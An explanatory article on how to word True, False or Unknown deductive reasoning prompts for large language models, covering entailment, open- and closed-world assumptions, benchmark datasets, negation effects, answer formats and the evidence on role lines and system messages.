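# Deductive reasoning prompts for large language models: asking for True, False or Unknown, and testing whether the answer was deduced

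## What a True, False or Unknown question asks

A deductive reasoning prompt contains a set of premises and a statement, and a large language model must decide whether the statement is True, False or Unknown on those premises alone. (A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next.) Researchers use such prompts to measure reasoning because logic determines the right answer and knowledge of the world should not matter. The same question comes up in ordinary work when somebody gives a model a set of rules and a case, such as the conditions of a grant and one applicant, and wants to know what the rules imply and what they leave open.

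### Entailment and the three answers

The premises in the prompt are the context, and the statement to be judged is the query. A context entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation where the whole context is true. Deduction is finding out what a context entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* contrasts entailment with inductive validity, where true premises make the conclusion very likely without guaranteeing it. For example, "Most teachers are patient" and "Carla is a teacher" make it likely that Carla is patient, but they do not entail it.

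Write P ⊨ Q for "the context P entails the query Q", and ¬Q for the negation of Q. The three answers are then, as Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, define them for their own set of test questions:

- True, if P ⊨ Q
- False, if P ⊨ ¬Q
- Unknown, if neither holds

If the context entails both the statement and its negation, it is inconsistent. No situation makes all of it true, so it entails every statement, and the question has no useful answer.

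The answer is False only if the context rules the query out; a lack of support is not enough. All three answers depend only on the context, not on what is true in the real world. If the context includes the statements that all cats are reptiles and that Tom is a cat, "Tom is a reptile" is True.

One small example will serve from here on. The context has five sentences:

> Anne is kind. Ben is loud. All kind people are patient. No patient person is loud. Every teacher is patient.

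The answer to the query "Anne is patient" is True, because Anne is kind and all kind people are patient. This step, from "if A then B" and A to B, is called modus ponens. The query "Anne is loud" needs one more such step. "No patient person is loud" means "if someone is patient, they are not loud", so Anne is not loud and the answer is False. The number of successive steps an answer needs is its proof depth, which is one for "Anne is patient" and two for "Anne is loud".

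"Ben is kind" is less obvious, because no sentence in the context connects Ben with kindness. Ben is loud, and no patient person is loud, so Ben is not patient. All kind people are patient, so Ben is not kind either. The answer is False, at depth two. Both steps use modus tollens, which lets us conclude not-A from "if A then B" and not-B.

The remaining statement, "Anne is a teacher", is Unknown. Every teacher is patient and Anne is patient, but people who aren't teachers may be patient too, so it doesn't follow that she is a teacher. Concluding that she is would run the rule backwards, from "if A then B" and B to A, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Nothing in the context shows that Anne is not a teacher, either.

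### Open and closed worlds

Unknown is a possible answer only under the open-world assumption, which leaves a statement undecided if the context neither proves nor disproves it. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that cannot be derived from the context counts as false. A traveller makes the closed-world assumption when they find no 9:40 train in the timetable and conclude that none runs. A doctor who finds no allergy in a patient's notes would be unwise to conclude that the patient has none.

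Under the closed-world assumption, "Anne is a teacher" becomes False and "Anne is not a teacher" becomes True, although the context has not changed. Programmers call this negation as failure, because failing to prove a statement counts as proof of its negation. It works well for databases but badly for either-or statements. If the context also includes "Carla or Dan is a teacher", neither "Carla is a teacher" nor "Dan is a teacher" follows, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts that statement.

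English does not mark which of the two conventions a speaker is using. A model that answers False to "Anne is a teacher" may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned correctly under the closed-world convention because the prompt didn't rule it out.

### Why Unknown takes more work

One derivation is enough to establish that "Anne is loud" is False. Whoever finds it can ignore the rest of the context, including the sentence about teachers and the one about Ben. No single derivation can establish Unknown, but there are two other ways to establish it.

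One way to show that the answer is Unknown is to derive everything that follows from the context and find neither the query nor its negation. The example has two people and four properties (kind, patient, loud, teacher), which give eight simple statements of the form "Anne is kind". The context settles all of them except "Anne is a teacher". With more people and properties, the list grows quickly. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) explain that they dropped all the Unknown items from one of their test sets because proving such an item would require listing and checking every possible fact.

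The other way is to describe two situations that both fit the context and disagree about the query. In both, Anne is kind, patient and not loud, while Ben is loud and is neither patient, kind nor a teacher. In one of them Anne teaches; in the other she does not. All five sentences hold in each, so the context cannot settle the matter. This is quick to check once somebody has written it down, though finding suitable situations can be hard. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) contains a proof that even for a very plain language of facts and if-then rules, deciding whether any situation satisfies a context is NP-complete. That puts it in a class of problems for which the known general methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. (By the same token a proof of True can be hard to find. Five sentences about Anne and Ben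 are nowhere near the worst case.)

An exhaustive search can also give the wrong answer if it lacks a necessary inference rule. Somebody who knows modus ponens but not modus tollens can search the whole example, fail to derive whether Ben is kind, and answer Unknown when the correct answer is False. Some of these differences in difficulty seem to affect language models too. The eight that Zheng and colleagues tested did better on questions whose answer was True than on those whose answer was False or Unknown.

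### Five test sets

Most experiments on deductive prompts use the same few question collections, and how those collections were built affects what a score means.

RuleTaker is the oldest of the five. For *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), a program generated small random sets of facts and rules, derived everything that followed by running the rules forwards, and used templates to turn the result into English ("If someone is young and round then they are kind"). The answers are True or False in a closed world, and proof depths range from 0, where the answer is stated in the context, to 5.

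Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) rebuilt these data in *ProofWriter* and attached proofs to the answers. They released a closed-world version and an open-world version that includes the answer Unknown. Later comparisons sometimes wrongly list ProofWriter as closed-world only.

ProofWriter's open-world labels do not quite match the definition of entailment given above. Tafjord and colleagues adopted the semantics of Datalog, a database query language, in which a fact holds only if the context states it or it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold. This allows repeated modus ponens but not modus tollens. For example, one context in their appendix includes "The lion is not big" and "If something chases the lion then it is big". It follows by modus tollens that the lion does not chase itself, but this conclusion is missing from the nine entries in the list of "all valid implications"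 for that context.

"Ben is kind" would therefore carry the label Unknown in ProofWriter's open-world version, where classical logic gives False. Here are the four queries under each convention:

| Query | Classical logic, open world | Closed world | ProofWriter, open-world version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is patient | True | True | True |
| Anne is loud | False | False | False |
| Anne is a teacher | Unknown | False | Unknown |
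| Ben is kind | False | False | Unknown |

It is hard to say how often this matters in practice. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) ran 600 ProofWriter questions through a method that uses an automated prover for the logic. They came across six questions labelled Unknown that can be proved True or False, and there may be others they didn't notice. A model that reasons classically will be marked wrong on such questions even though its answer is correct.

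*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA. Each question requires moving up a small hierarchy of categories using only modus ponens (Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous), and the answer is True or False, never Unknown. The categories can be real, contrary to fact or invented, and the questions include distractor sentences to keep a model from guessing the answer without reasoning.

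*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains 487 sets of premises with 1,430 conclusions, each labelled True, False or Unknown. Students and researchers wrote them, starting some from random Wikipedia pages and others from logical templates. They also translated each sentence into first-order logic, the standard notation for "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if", so that an inference engine could check the labels. The language is far more natural than in the generated datasets, but the content mostly agrees with the real world, so a model may answer some questions correctly without using the premises.

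*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is the newest of these datasets. It uses a program to generate each argument, then fills it with sentences drawn at random from a large collection of general statements, so that the English varies while the content is mostly untrue. Its 7,000 questions use seven forms of argument, including modus tollens, under the open-world assumption, and the third answer is called Uncertain. Queries with that answer introduce a sentence from outside the argument, while True and False queries reuse one from inside it. This difference is a shortcut, a surface regularity that predicts the right answer without any inference.

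### The parts of a prompt

A complete prompt for the example might read:

> Using only the statements below, decide whether the query is True, False or Unknown. Anne is kind. Ben is loud. All kind people are patient. No patient person is loud. Every teacher is patient. Query: Ben is kind.

A True, False or Unknown prompt has an instruction, a list of permitted answers, a context and a query. Prompt writers often add more, such as a system message, which comes before the user's message and sets the model's role and general rules. They may also put solved examples before the real question. A prompt with these examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot. Chen and colleagues also put a list of valid argument forms at the start of their prompts.

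The prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, such as "Ben is loud, so Ben is not patient, so Ben is not kind". Models used to write one mainly because the prompt requested it or showed examples. Developers have since trained reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), to write a long chain of thought on their own. Many of these models have a setting for thinking effort, which controls how much they write before answering and can sometimes turn this writing off. Two people who send the same prompt to the same model may therefore be testing different things if their settings differ.

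### What would count as deducing the answer

Clark and colleagues left open whether their model was "actually 'reasoning'", and what that would mean for a neural network. They claimed only that it reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner. That caution still seems right, but "genuine deduction" can be defined in a way that experiments can test, using five requirements.

1. The answer is right. This is the least one can ask, and it proves little. A guesser gets a third of three-way questions right if the answers are evenly spread, and a model that calls everything unstated False will get "Ben is kind" right without having noticed that Ben is loud.

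2. The answer survives changes that keep the logic. "All kind people are patient" is equivalent to "Anyone who is not patient is not kind", a rewriting known as contraposition. Shuffling the sentences, or renaming Anne throughout, makes no logical difference either. None of this should move a single answer.

3. The answer changes when the logic changes. Turn "All kind people are patient" into "All patient people are kind". The words are nearly the same, yet every one of the four queries is now Unknown. A model that still answers True to "Anne is patient" was probably matching words. *RobustLR* (2022) pairs edits of this sort, which alter the logic, with equivalent rewritings such as contraposition, because a model can pass either test alone by being too stubborn or too jumpy.

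4. The answer comes with valid steps. Saparov and He translated each sentence of a model's chain of thought back into logic and checked whether it followed from what came before, to see whether the model had reached "the right answer for the right reason". "The context does not mention that Ben is kind, so False" would fail this check in an open world, though its last word is correct.

5. The answer depends on those steps. A model could settle on False first and compose a respectable proof afterwards. Tafjord and colleagues met the problem early: when their model wrote a whole proof in one go, they could not be sure that the proof reflected steps the model would actually take. Their remedy was to have it derive one conclusion at a time and add each to the context, so that later steps could build on earlier ones. With an ordinary chatbot one has to interfere instead, for instance by changing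 "Ben is not patient" to "Ben is patient" in the middle of the chain and letting the model carry on. If it still answers False, then either it went back to the context and caught the tampering, or the written steps were never doing the work, and a good experiment has to tell those two apart.

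## Wording the question and defining the answers

The short prompt for Anne and Ben lists three answers without defining them, and a model has to guess whether unstated things count as false. A fuller prompt might read:

> You will see a context, which is a list of statements, and a query, which is one more statement. Decide what the context implies about the query.
>
> True: the query holds in every situation in which the whole context holds.
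> False: the query fails in every situation in which the whole context holds.
> Unknown: the query holds in some of those situations and fails in others.
>
> The context is not a complete description. Do not count a statement as false just because it does not follow from the context.
>
> Treat every statement in the context as true, and use no other knowledge about these people or properties.
>
> Context: Anne is kind. Ben is loud. All kind people are patient. No patient person is loud. Every teacher is patient.
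>
> Query: Ben is kind.
>
> Give your reasoning, then write True, False or Unknown alone on the last line.

Each piece guards against a particular mistake:

| Piece | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Task | The model judges whether the query is plausible, not whether it follows |
| Definitions | "Anne is a teacher" comes out True, because her patience makes it a little more likely |
| World assumption | "Anne is a teacher" comes out False, because nothing shows that she teaches |
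| Premises true, no outside knowledge | "Ben is kind" comes out Unknown, because real people can be both loud and kind |
| Query set apart from the context | The model takes "Ben is kind" as a sixth premise, which makes the context inconsistent |
| Answer format | The reasoning is right, but a scoring program cannot find the answer |

### The three definitions

Published templates define the answers more loosely. Chen and colleagues ask for TRUE when the premises "lead to" the statement, FALSE when they "directly contradict" it, and UNCERTAIN when they "neither support nor contradict" it. In the template for FOLIO questions from the Enigmata Project, a collection of puzzles for training and testing models, True means that the conclusion "logically follows from the premises", False that it contradicts them, and Unknown that the premises alone cannot settle it. *The Imperfective Paradox in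 Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether phrases like "was building" imply that the work was finished, uses Unknown when the statement might be true but the premise does not "explicitly" guarantee it.

Some of these words cause problems in the Anne and Ben example. No sentence in the context directly contradicts "Ben is kind"; the contradiction takes two steps to derive, so a model that interprets the wording literally could answer Uncertain. Anne's patience weakly supports "Anne is a teacher", so "neither support nor contradict" doesn't quite fit the only undecided query. "Anne is patient" follows from the context, but no sentence states it explicitly. Enigmata's wording avoids all three problems.

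It isn't clear how much this matters. Chen and colleagues kept their general instructions much the same in all their prompts, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the word "directly". Models do over-use Uncertain on JustLogic, and the definition may be one of several causes. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) copies the same three definitions, including the word "directly".

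### Unstated facts, outside knowledge and "some"

None of these templates names the open-world assumption. The definition of the third answer has to convey it, which is probably enough if the definition is good. Leaving the convention unstated is riskier when there are only two answers. In 2023, Tang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on closed-world family trees with prompts that asked for True or False but did not say how to treat unstated facts. Their few-shot prompts showed the convention only through a solved example, written by ChatGPT, in which a statement was rejected "since there is no fact that supports" a step it needed. Their zero-shot prompts had no such example.

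Outside knowledge also causes errors in newer models. Zheng and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, found that accuracy on Unknown questions was low partly because the content conflicted with real-world knowledge. When a model could not reach a definite conclusion, it tended to bring in facts the question had not given.

The JustLogic and Enigmata templates both forbid the model to use real-world knowledge, JustLogic's before the question and Enigmata's in a note at the very end. As evidence that the instruction works, JustLogic reports no consistent difference in accuracy, across five models, between questions whose conclusions are true in the real world and questions whose conclusions are false. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the instruction and to solved examples in which the right answer disagrees with the facts. But they did not test the same questions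 without the instruction, so the models might have ignored their knowledge anyway. The instruction is short, so it seems sensible to keep it.

Words like "some" and "or" need a convention as well. In conversation, "Some kind people are teachers" suggests that not all of them are, and "Carla or Dan is a teacher" suggests that they aren't both teachers. In logic, neither conclusion follows. If we add "Some kind people are teachers" to the context, the query "Not all kind people are teachers" is Unknown on the logical reading and True on the conversational one.

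In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the readings models choose when they think at length with those they choose when they think little or not at all. Full thinking moved GPT-5 and 30 of 40 open reasoning models towards the logical reading of "some", "or", or both. With full thinking, Qwen3-32B chose the conversational reading of "some" 51 percentage points less often, but DeepSeek-V4 moved towards the conversational reading.

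The format of the question mattered too. Thinking moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 21 points towards the conversational reading of "some" when the choices were Yes or No, but 5 points towards the logical reading when there were three choices. The three-choice prompt also asked a slightly different question, about what follows from the sentence rather than what the speaker believes. A prompt writer can remove the ambiguity with one line saying that "some" means at least one and possibly all, and that "or" allows both.

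### Naming the forms of argument

JustLogic's template names its seven forms of argument without giving their patterns. Chen and colleagues wondered whether such technical terms might confuse a model that knows little logic, so they ran a chain-of-thought prompt with and without the mention of propositional logic. With the mention, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.8% for Llama3-8B, from 58.3% to 64.6% for Llama3-70B, and from 50.0% to 51.8% for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o, it fell slightly, from 67.4% to 65.6%.

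The results for the two Llama models support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the mention is generally helpful. For both GPT models, the score without the mention lies inside the 95% confidence interval of the score with it, so the test shows no clear effect. The test also cannot separate the effect of the list of names from that of the instruction to reason "with propositional logic".

A model can name an argument form and still misapply it. In one JustLogic question, two premises lead from the same supposition to opposite conclusions, so the supposition must be false. This is reductio ad absurdum, which is on the list. Llama3-70B labeled its reasoning modus tollens, which doesn't apply there.

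These four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Chen and colleagues left reasoning models out of the comparison because they think such models don't need specific prompting techniques. GPT-5.5 later scored 88.8% with the list in its prompt, but they report no score for it without the list. Modus ponens and modus tollens, two of the seven forms, are enough for Anne and Ben. It may help to write out their patterns as well as name them, though this comparison didn't test that.

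### "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that"

The wording of the question determines which answers make sense. If the premises don't settle whether Anne is a teacher, the answer to "Is it true that Anne is a teacher?" is Unknown, but the answer to "Does it follow that Anne is a teacher?" is No, which leaves open whether she is one. Offering True, False and Unknown as answers to "Does it follow?" mixes up the two questions, and a model's answer of False may then reflect a correct judgment that the statement doesn't follow.

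Tang and colleagues tested two kinds of wording on one family tree. Two prompts asked ChatGPT to predict True or False, and a third asked whether the rules and facts imply the statement, Yes or No. ChatGPT scored 54.5%, 51.5% and 53.8%, respectively, while guessing would score about 50%. With about 600 statements, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

There is much better evidence from July 2026. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 Yes-or-No questions about words like "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, then it is probable that Savir will be there. If Savir only might be there, it doesn't follow that this is probable. They asked about each inference in five ways and then negated the question, which reverses the right answer. Average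 accuracy over all the models was:

| Question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that...? | 71.0% | Is it false that...? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that...? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that...? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that...? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that...? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that...? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 48.8% |
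| Does it follow that...? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that...? | 29.2% |

Without negation, the choice of question hardly matters. When asked "Does it not follow that...?", models were right only 29% of the time, whereas guessing, or mere confusion about the negation, would make them right about half the time. They seem to be answering a different question, which is partly understandable because "Does it not follow that she is patient?" often means "Surely it follows?" and invites a Yes.

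Hasan and colleagues checked this by comparing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefixed words and 33.6% with the separate "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of Yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. So some of these errors come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. The simplest fix is to put any negation in the query instead of the question, as in "Query: Anne is not a teacher."

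The study also separates a preference for one answer from sensitivity to the logic. Hasan and colleagues take the questions whose right answer is Yes and those whose right answer is No, and compute accuracy on each, giving valid and invalid inferences equal weight. Then

- answer bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)
- competence floor = the lower of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No)

Polarity sensitivity is accuracy on the plain questions minus accuracy on the negated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 74% of the Yes questions and 64% of the No questions right, so its bias was 10 points towards Yes and its floor was 64%. Its polarity sensitivity was 26 points. Qwen3-0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, which reflects a bias towards Yes rather than weak reasoning. On the plain questions, it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and rejected only 3% of the invalid ones.

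Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, the level of random guessing. The ambiguous negations aren't the main reason, because only ten models have a floor above that level on the plain questions alone. But Hasan and colleagues turned thinking off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, so the same models might do much better if allowed to think more.

### Changes that should make no difference

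In *Brittlebench* (first posted in March 2026, revised in October), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues changed the prompts in six multiple-choice test sets, including one on logical reasoning, while keeping their meaning. They made word-level changes such as typos and odd spacing, added padding such as quotation marks and blank lines, added extra material such as personas, or paraphrased the prompts. For each kind of change, they report the drop in accuracy under the worst variant, averaged over the test sets. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to word-level changes and 0.4 to paraphrases, while GPT-5 with minimal thinking lost 9.3 and 5.7. The small Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points to padding.

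Taking the worst of several variants exaggerates the typical effect, and since Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, some of the drop is ordinary variation between runs. The effect on comparisons between models is more worrying, because a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Chain of thought helped little, reducing the average drop for Claude Opus 4.5 under the most damaging word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. None of these test sets asks for True, False or Unknown, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a difference of two or three points between two deductive prompts means little if the experimenter has tried only one wording of each.

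Changing the instructions can have larger effects, at least on small models at low reasoning effort. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained one model to write prompts for another after reading ten of its attempts, each marked right or wrong. The second model was gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. On the Enigmata puzzles, it scored about 35% with a bare prompt containing little more than the question and an answer format, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 51.6% with prompts by the trained model. The puzzles are of many kinds, so these gains don't measure deduction specifically, but the trained prompt writers also beat their untrained version on JustLogic, which was not in their training data. A person can use the same method by running a prompt on ten questions, reading the mistakes, and writing instructions to prevent them. A second round helped less, with models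 gaining at most three points in nearly every case from revising their own prompts.

### Sentences or symbols

The context can also be written in first-order logic:

> kind(Anne)
> loud(Ben)
> ∀x (kind(x) → patient(x))
> ∀x (patient(x) → ¬loud(x))
> ∀x (teacher(x) → patient(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if ... then". The notation shows exactly what "no patient person is loud" covers, but models are trained on far more English than logical notation.

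Tang and colleagues found that whether ChatGPT did better with English sentences or logical notation depended on the problem. When the family tree used ordinary words such as "parent" and "aunt", ChatGPT scored 69.3% with English sentences and 61.4% with logical notation. When they replaced the words with symbols such as r1 and r2, it scored 52.6% with notation and 49.0% with English. Notation also scored higher when the relations contradicted common sense, at 52.6% to 48.7%. Asking ChatGPT to think step by step widened the gap on the symbol version, to 56.1% with notation and 51.1% with English.

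These results come from one model and one family tree, and most of the scores for symbols are close to chance. The higher scores in English may not reflect better deduction. When Tang and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the relevant facts about the family, it scored 78.2% without the rules and 72.7% with them. Presumably it had already learned what "aunt" means in training and didn't need to deduce anything.

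Symbols should at least be recognizable as symbols. When Tang and colleagues used random strings of letters as names, ChatGPT interpreted "atis" as "artist" and "ntoea" as "not outgoing", then reasoned from those invented meanings.

Another approach is to keep the English and have the model write the formulas. Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025), in *In the Mood for Inference*, did this with Zephyr, a small open model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to translate a premise and a conclusion into first-order logic, and then to choose one of three labels that correspond to True, False and Unknown. When the model translated first instead of giving the label directly, its accuracy on conditional sentences rose from 48.4 to 74.7% where the answer was True and from 0 to 54.7% where it was False, but fell from 50.9 to 43.6% where it was Unknown. On sentences with quantifiers such as "all"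 and "some", accuracy on the Unknown items fell from 96.9 to 29.2%.

Noble and colleagues think that writing formulas makes the model attend to the logic even when the formulas are wrong, as they often were. For the quantifier sentences, the formulas may instead have made the model more likely to report a connection whether or not there was one. Current models are much more accurate to begin with. Most of those that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2026 got over 98% of the True questions right, so formulas could improve those results very little. They might still help with False and Unknown questions.

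### Free text or a fixed label

The last part of the prompt sets the format of the response. The "strict logician" template in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* allows only one word. Enigmata's template asks for the label inside a code block, where a program can easily find it. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* extends JustLogic's template by asking for brief reasoning that doesn't repeat the paragraph, followed by the label on a new line.

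A one-word answer is the easiest to score, but it leaves no room for written steps if the model doesn't think before answering. If the prompt asks for both reasoning and a label, the label should come last, because reasoning written after the label can't change it.

A scoring program may also fail to find the answer in free text. Hasan and colleagues looked for Yes or No at the start of each response and counted anything else as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave neither in 61.5% of cases, so its accuracy was only 20.2%. When it did give one, it was right about 52% of the time. That is no better than guessing, but most of the responses counted as wrong simply had no Yes or No at the start. Qwen3-4B did not follow the requested format in up to 96% of cases until the researchers restricted its output to Yes or No.

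Software can impose such a restriction by blocking every word except the permitted labels. A program can then always read the answer, but the model may not have worked it out. Noble and colleagues restricted Zephyr to three labels, and without the formulas it got 96.9% of the Unknown quantifier items right, 70.0% of the True ones and 3.5% of the False ones. If the output is unrestricted, unreadable answers need their own category. Counting them as Unknown would give a model credit for the hardest of the three answers whenever it failed to give a readable one.

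## Role lines and system messages

The example prompt for Anne and Ben puts everything in the user's message. Many published prompts also have a system message, which often gives the model a role, such as a logician or a helpful assistant. Chat software joins the two messages into one text, with markers showing where each begins, and the model continues that text. The model processes the system message like any other text, except that developers train models to treat it as standing instructions that usually take priority over the user's.

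Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how a single word in a system message affects some small models. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer about 14,000 multiple-choice questions as a particular kind of student, and changed only the word before "student". By copying internal activity from one run into another, they found that the early layers encode what the word means and that middle layers then use it in choosing an answer. The effect was tiny. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with unflattering words than with flattering ones.

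A role line such as "You are a careful logician" might help because models learn from human writing, in which logicians answer such questions more carefully than most people do. It might also do nothing, because the rest of the prompt already makes it obvious that the task is logic, and developers train chat models to answer correctly without being told they are experts. The role line also contains no information about the question, so it doesn't settle whether "Anne is a teacher" should be False or Unknown.

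### Role lines in published prompts

Tang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the system message "You are a helpful assistant with deductive reasoning abilities." In their chain-of-thought prompts, they added to this message a request for one rule and a few facts that would decide the statement. They report no comparison with and without the role line, so their use of it isn't evidence that it works. It wasn't enough by itself, since ChatGPT stayed close to chance on the family tree with symbols. They also didn't try the line on three-way questions.

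Such lines are still common. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (November 2026) began every prompt with the same line, "You are a flawless logical reasoning engine", in the user's message and with no system message. They asked sixteen open-weight models for True, False or Indeterminate. Some of the contexts contain contradictions, and for these they counted Indeterminate as correct. Models without reasoning training scored essentially zero on them. But the prompt doesn't explain what to answer when premises conflict, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have interpreted the labels differently. A sentence explaining how to label such cases would probably have helped more than the word "flawless".

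The prompts for ProofWriter in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) have two role lines. The system message is "You are a helpful reasoning assistant", and the user's message begins "You are a careful logician. Use classical deductive reasoning." The last sentence gives a substantive instruction, but the wrong one for this test. It also appears in the closed-world prompt, which permits only True and False, although classical reasoning would support neither answer for "Anne is a teacher". In the open-world version, a classical logician would answer False to "Ben is kind", but ProofWriter's label would be Unknown.

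*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) includes a more useful system message for FOLIO. It begins "You are a logician", but most of it describes the task, which is to translate the question into the proof-checking language Lean, try to prove the statement or its negation, and answer Uncertain if both attempts fail.

No 2026 study seems to have varied a role line or a system message on True, False or Unknown questions. The closest is *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), where the permitted answers are yes, no and undetermined. One version of its prompt asks for "strict formal logic", another asks for everyday reasoning, and a third has the model decide which of the two suits the question. These are instructions about how to interpret the sentences, not roles, so evidence about roles has to come from other kinds of test.

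### An expert role on the LSAT

The most careful experiment uses the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past tests, 633 on logical reasoning and 404 on reading comprehension. Each question has five choices, and each model answered under three conditions:

- **No system message.** The user's message begins "Here is an LSAT Logical Reasoning question. What is the answer?", or the equivalent for reading comprehension.
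- **Expert role with a method.** The system message begins "You are a world-class LSAT instructor who has scored a perfect 180." For logical reasoning, it then prescribes five steps: find the conclusion and premises, name the pattern of reasoning, find the gap or flaw, eliminate each wrong choice with a reason, and check the chosen answer against the question. It also asks the model to think step by step.
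- **Letter only.** The system message begins "Respond with ONLY the letter of the correct answer" and forbids anything else.

The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | No system message | Expert role with a method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
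| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between conditions. This doesn't show that the prompts worked equally well, so Ku also tested whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points. Ku compared each of the three pairs of conditions on all questions and on each of the two question types, giving nine comparisons per model. For GPT-5, the data ruled out such a difference in all nine. The main text reports the same result for Claude Opus 4, but the appendix table shows one reading comprehension comparison where the data didn't rule it out. For the two small distilled models, the data didn't rule it out in any of the nine, so an effect of a few points remains possible.

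Ku mentions one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 99.1% on logical reasoning with no system message, 97.5% with the expert role and 98.1% with the letter only (p = 0.009). That is roughly 6, 16 and 12 mistakes. Kimi K2 Thinking shows a similar dip in the appendix, from 97.8% with no system message to 95.9% with the expert role (p = 0.046), which Ku doesn't discuss. Eight models and two types of question made sixteen such tests, so about one should fall below 0.05 by chance. The dips could also be real, because the prescribed method has the model look for a gap or flaw in every argument, and some LSAT questions only ask what follows from a passage. The role and the method were always used together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

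Most of these models had almost no room to improve, so the experiment is better at showing that the role does little harm than that it can't help. The distilled 7B model had plenty of room, though, and its logical reasoning scores were 54.0%, 54.0% and 53.9%. The letter-only condition did no damage either, presumably because all eight models still think before they reply. (Turning thinking off did lower scores in the two models that allow it.)

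Ku also ran the three conditions on a newer test of 77 questions, where the distilled Llama model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%. The apparent 17-point gain from a system message vanished on the larger set.

All this is indirect evidence about deductive prompts that ask for True, False or Unknown. An LSAT question guarantees that one of five choices is right, so a model can choose the best by comparing them, without having to make anything like the decision between False and Unknown.

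### Experts, names and personalities

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models that, unlike Ku's, don't reason at length. The 27 tasks included logic grid puzzles, for which the role line was like "You are an expert in logic grid puzzles". They also had a model write a description of a more specialized expert for each question, and they tried lines that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green."

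Expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Averaged over models and tasks, simple hand-written roles gave no significant gain, while more specialized roles gave a small one. However, with a very narrow specialist role, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on only half as many.

The irrelevant lines hurt performance more than one would expect, by almost 30 points in the worst cases. For each task, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the worst of twelve names or six colors, which exaggerates the effect of a typical name. Still, the worst line made a significant difference in up to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and larger models were no more robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters. It seems wise to leave irrelevant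 details out of a system message, even for a large model.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that lines like "You are a world-class physics expert" don't reliably improve accuracy on hard academic questions, and that playing a layperson or a toddler often lowers it. They recommend giving instructions about the task instead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of *Prompting Science Report 4*, says in the same article that personas matter less today than people assumed when these models first came out.

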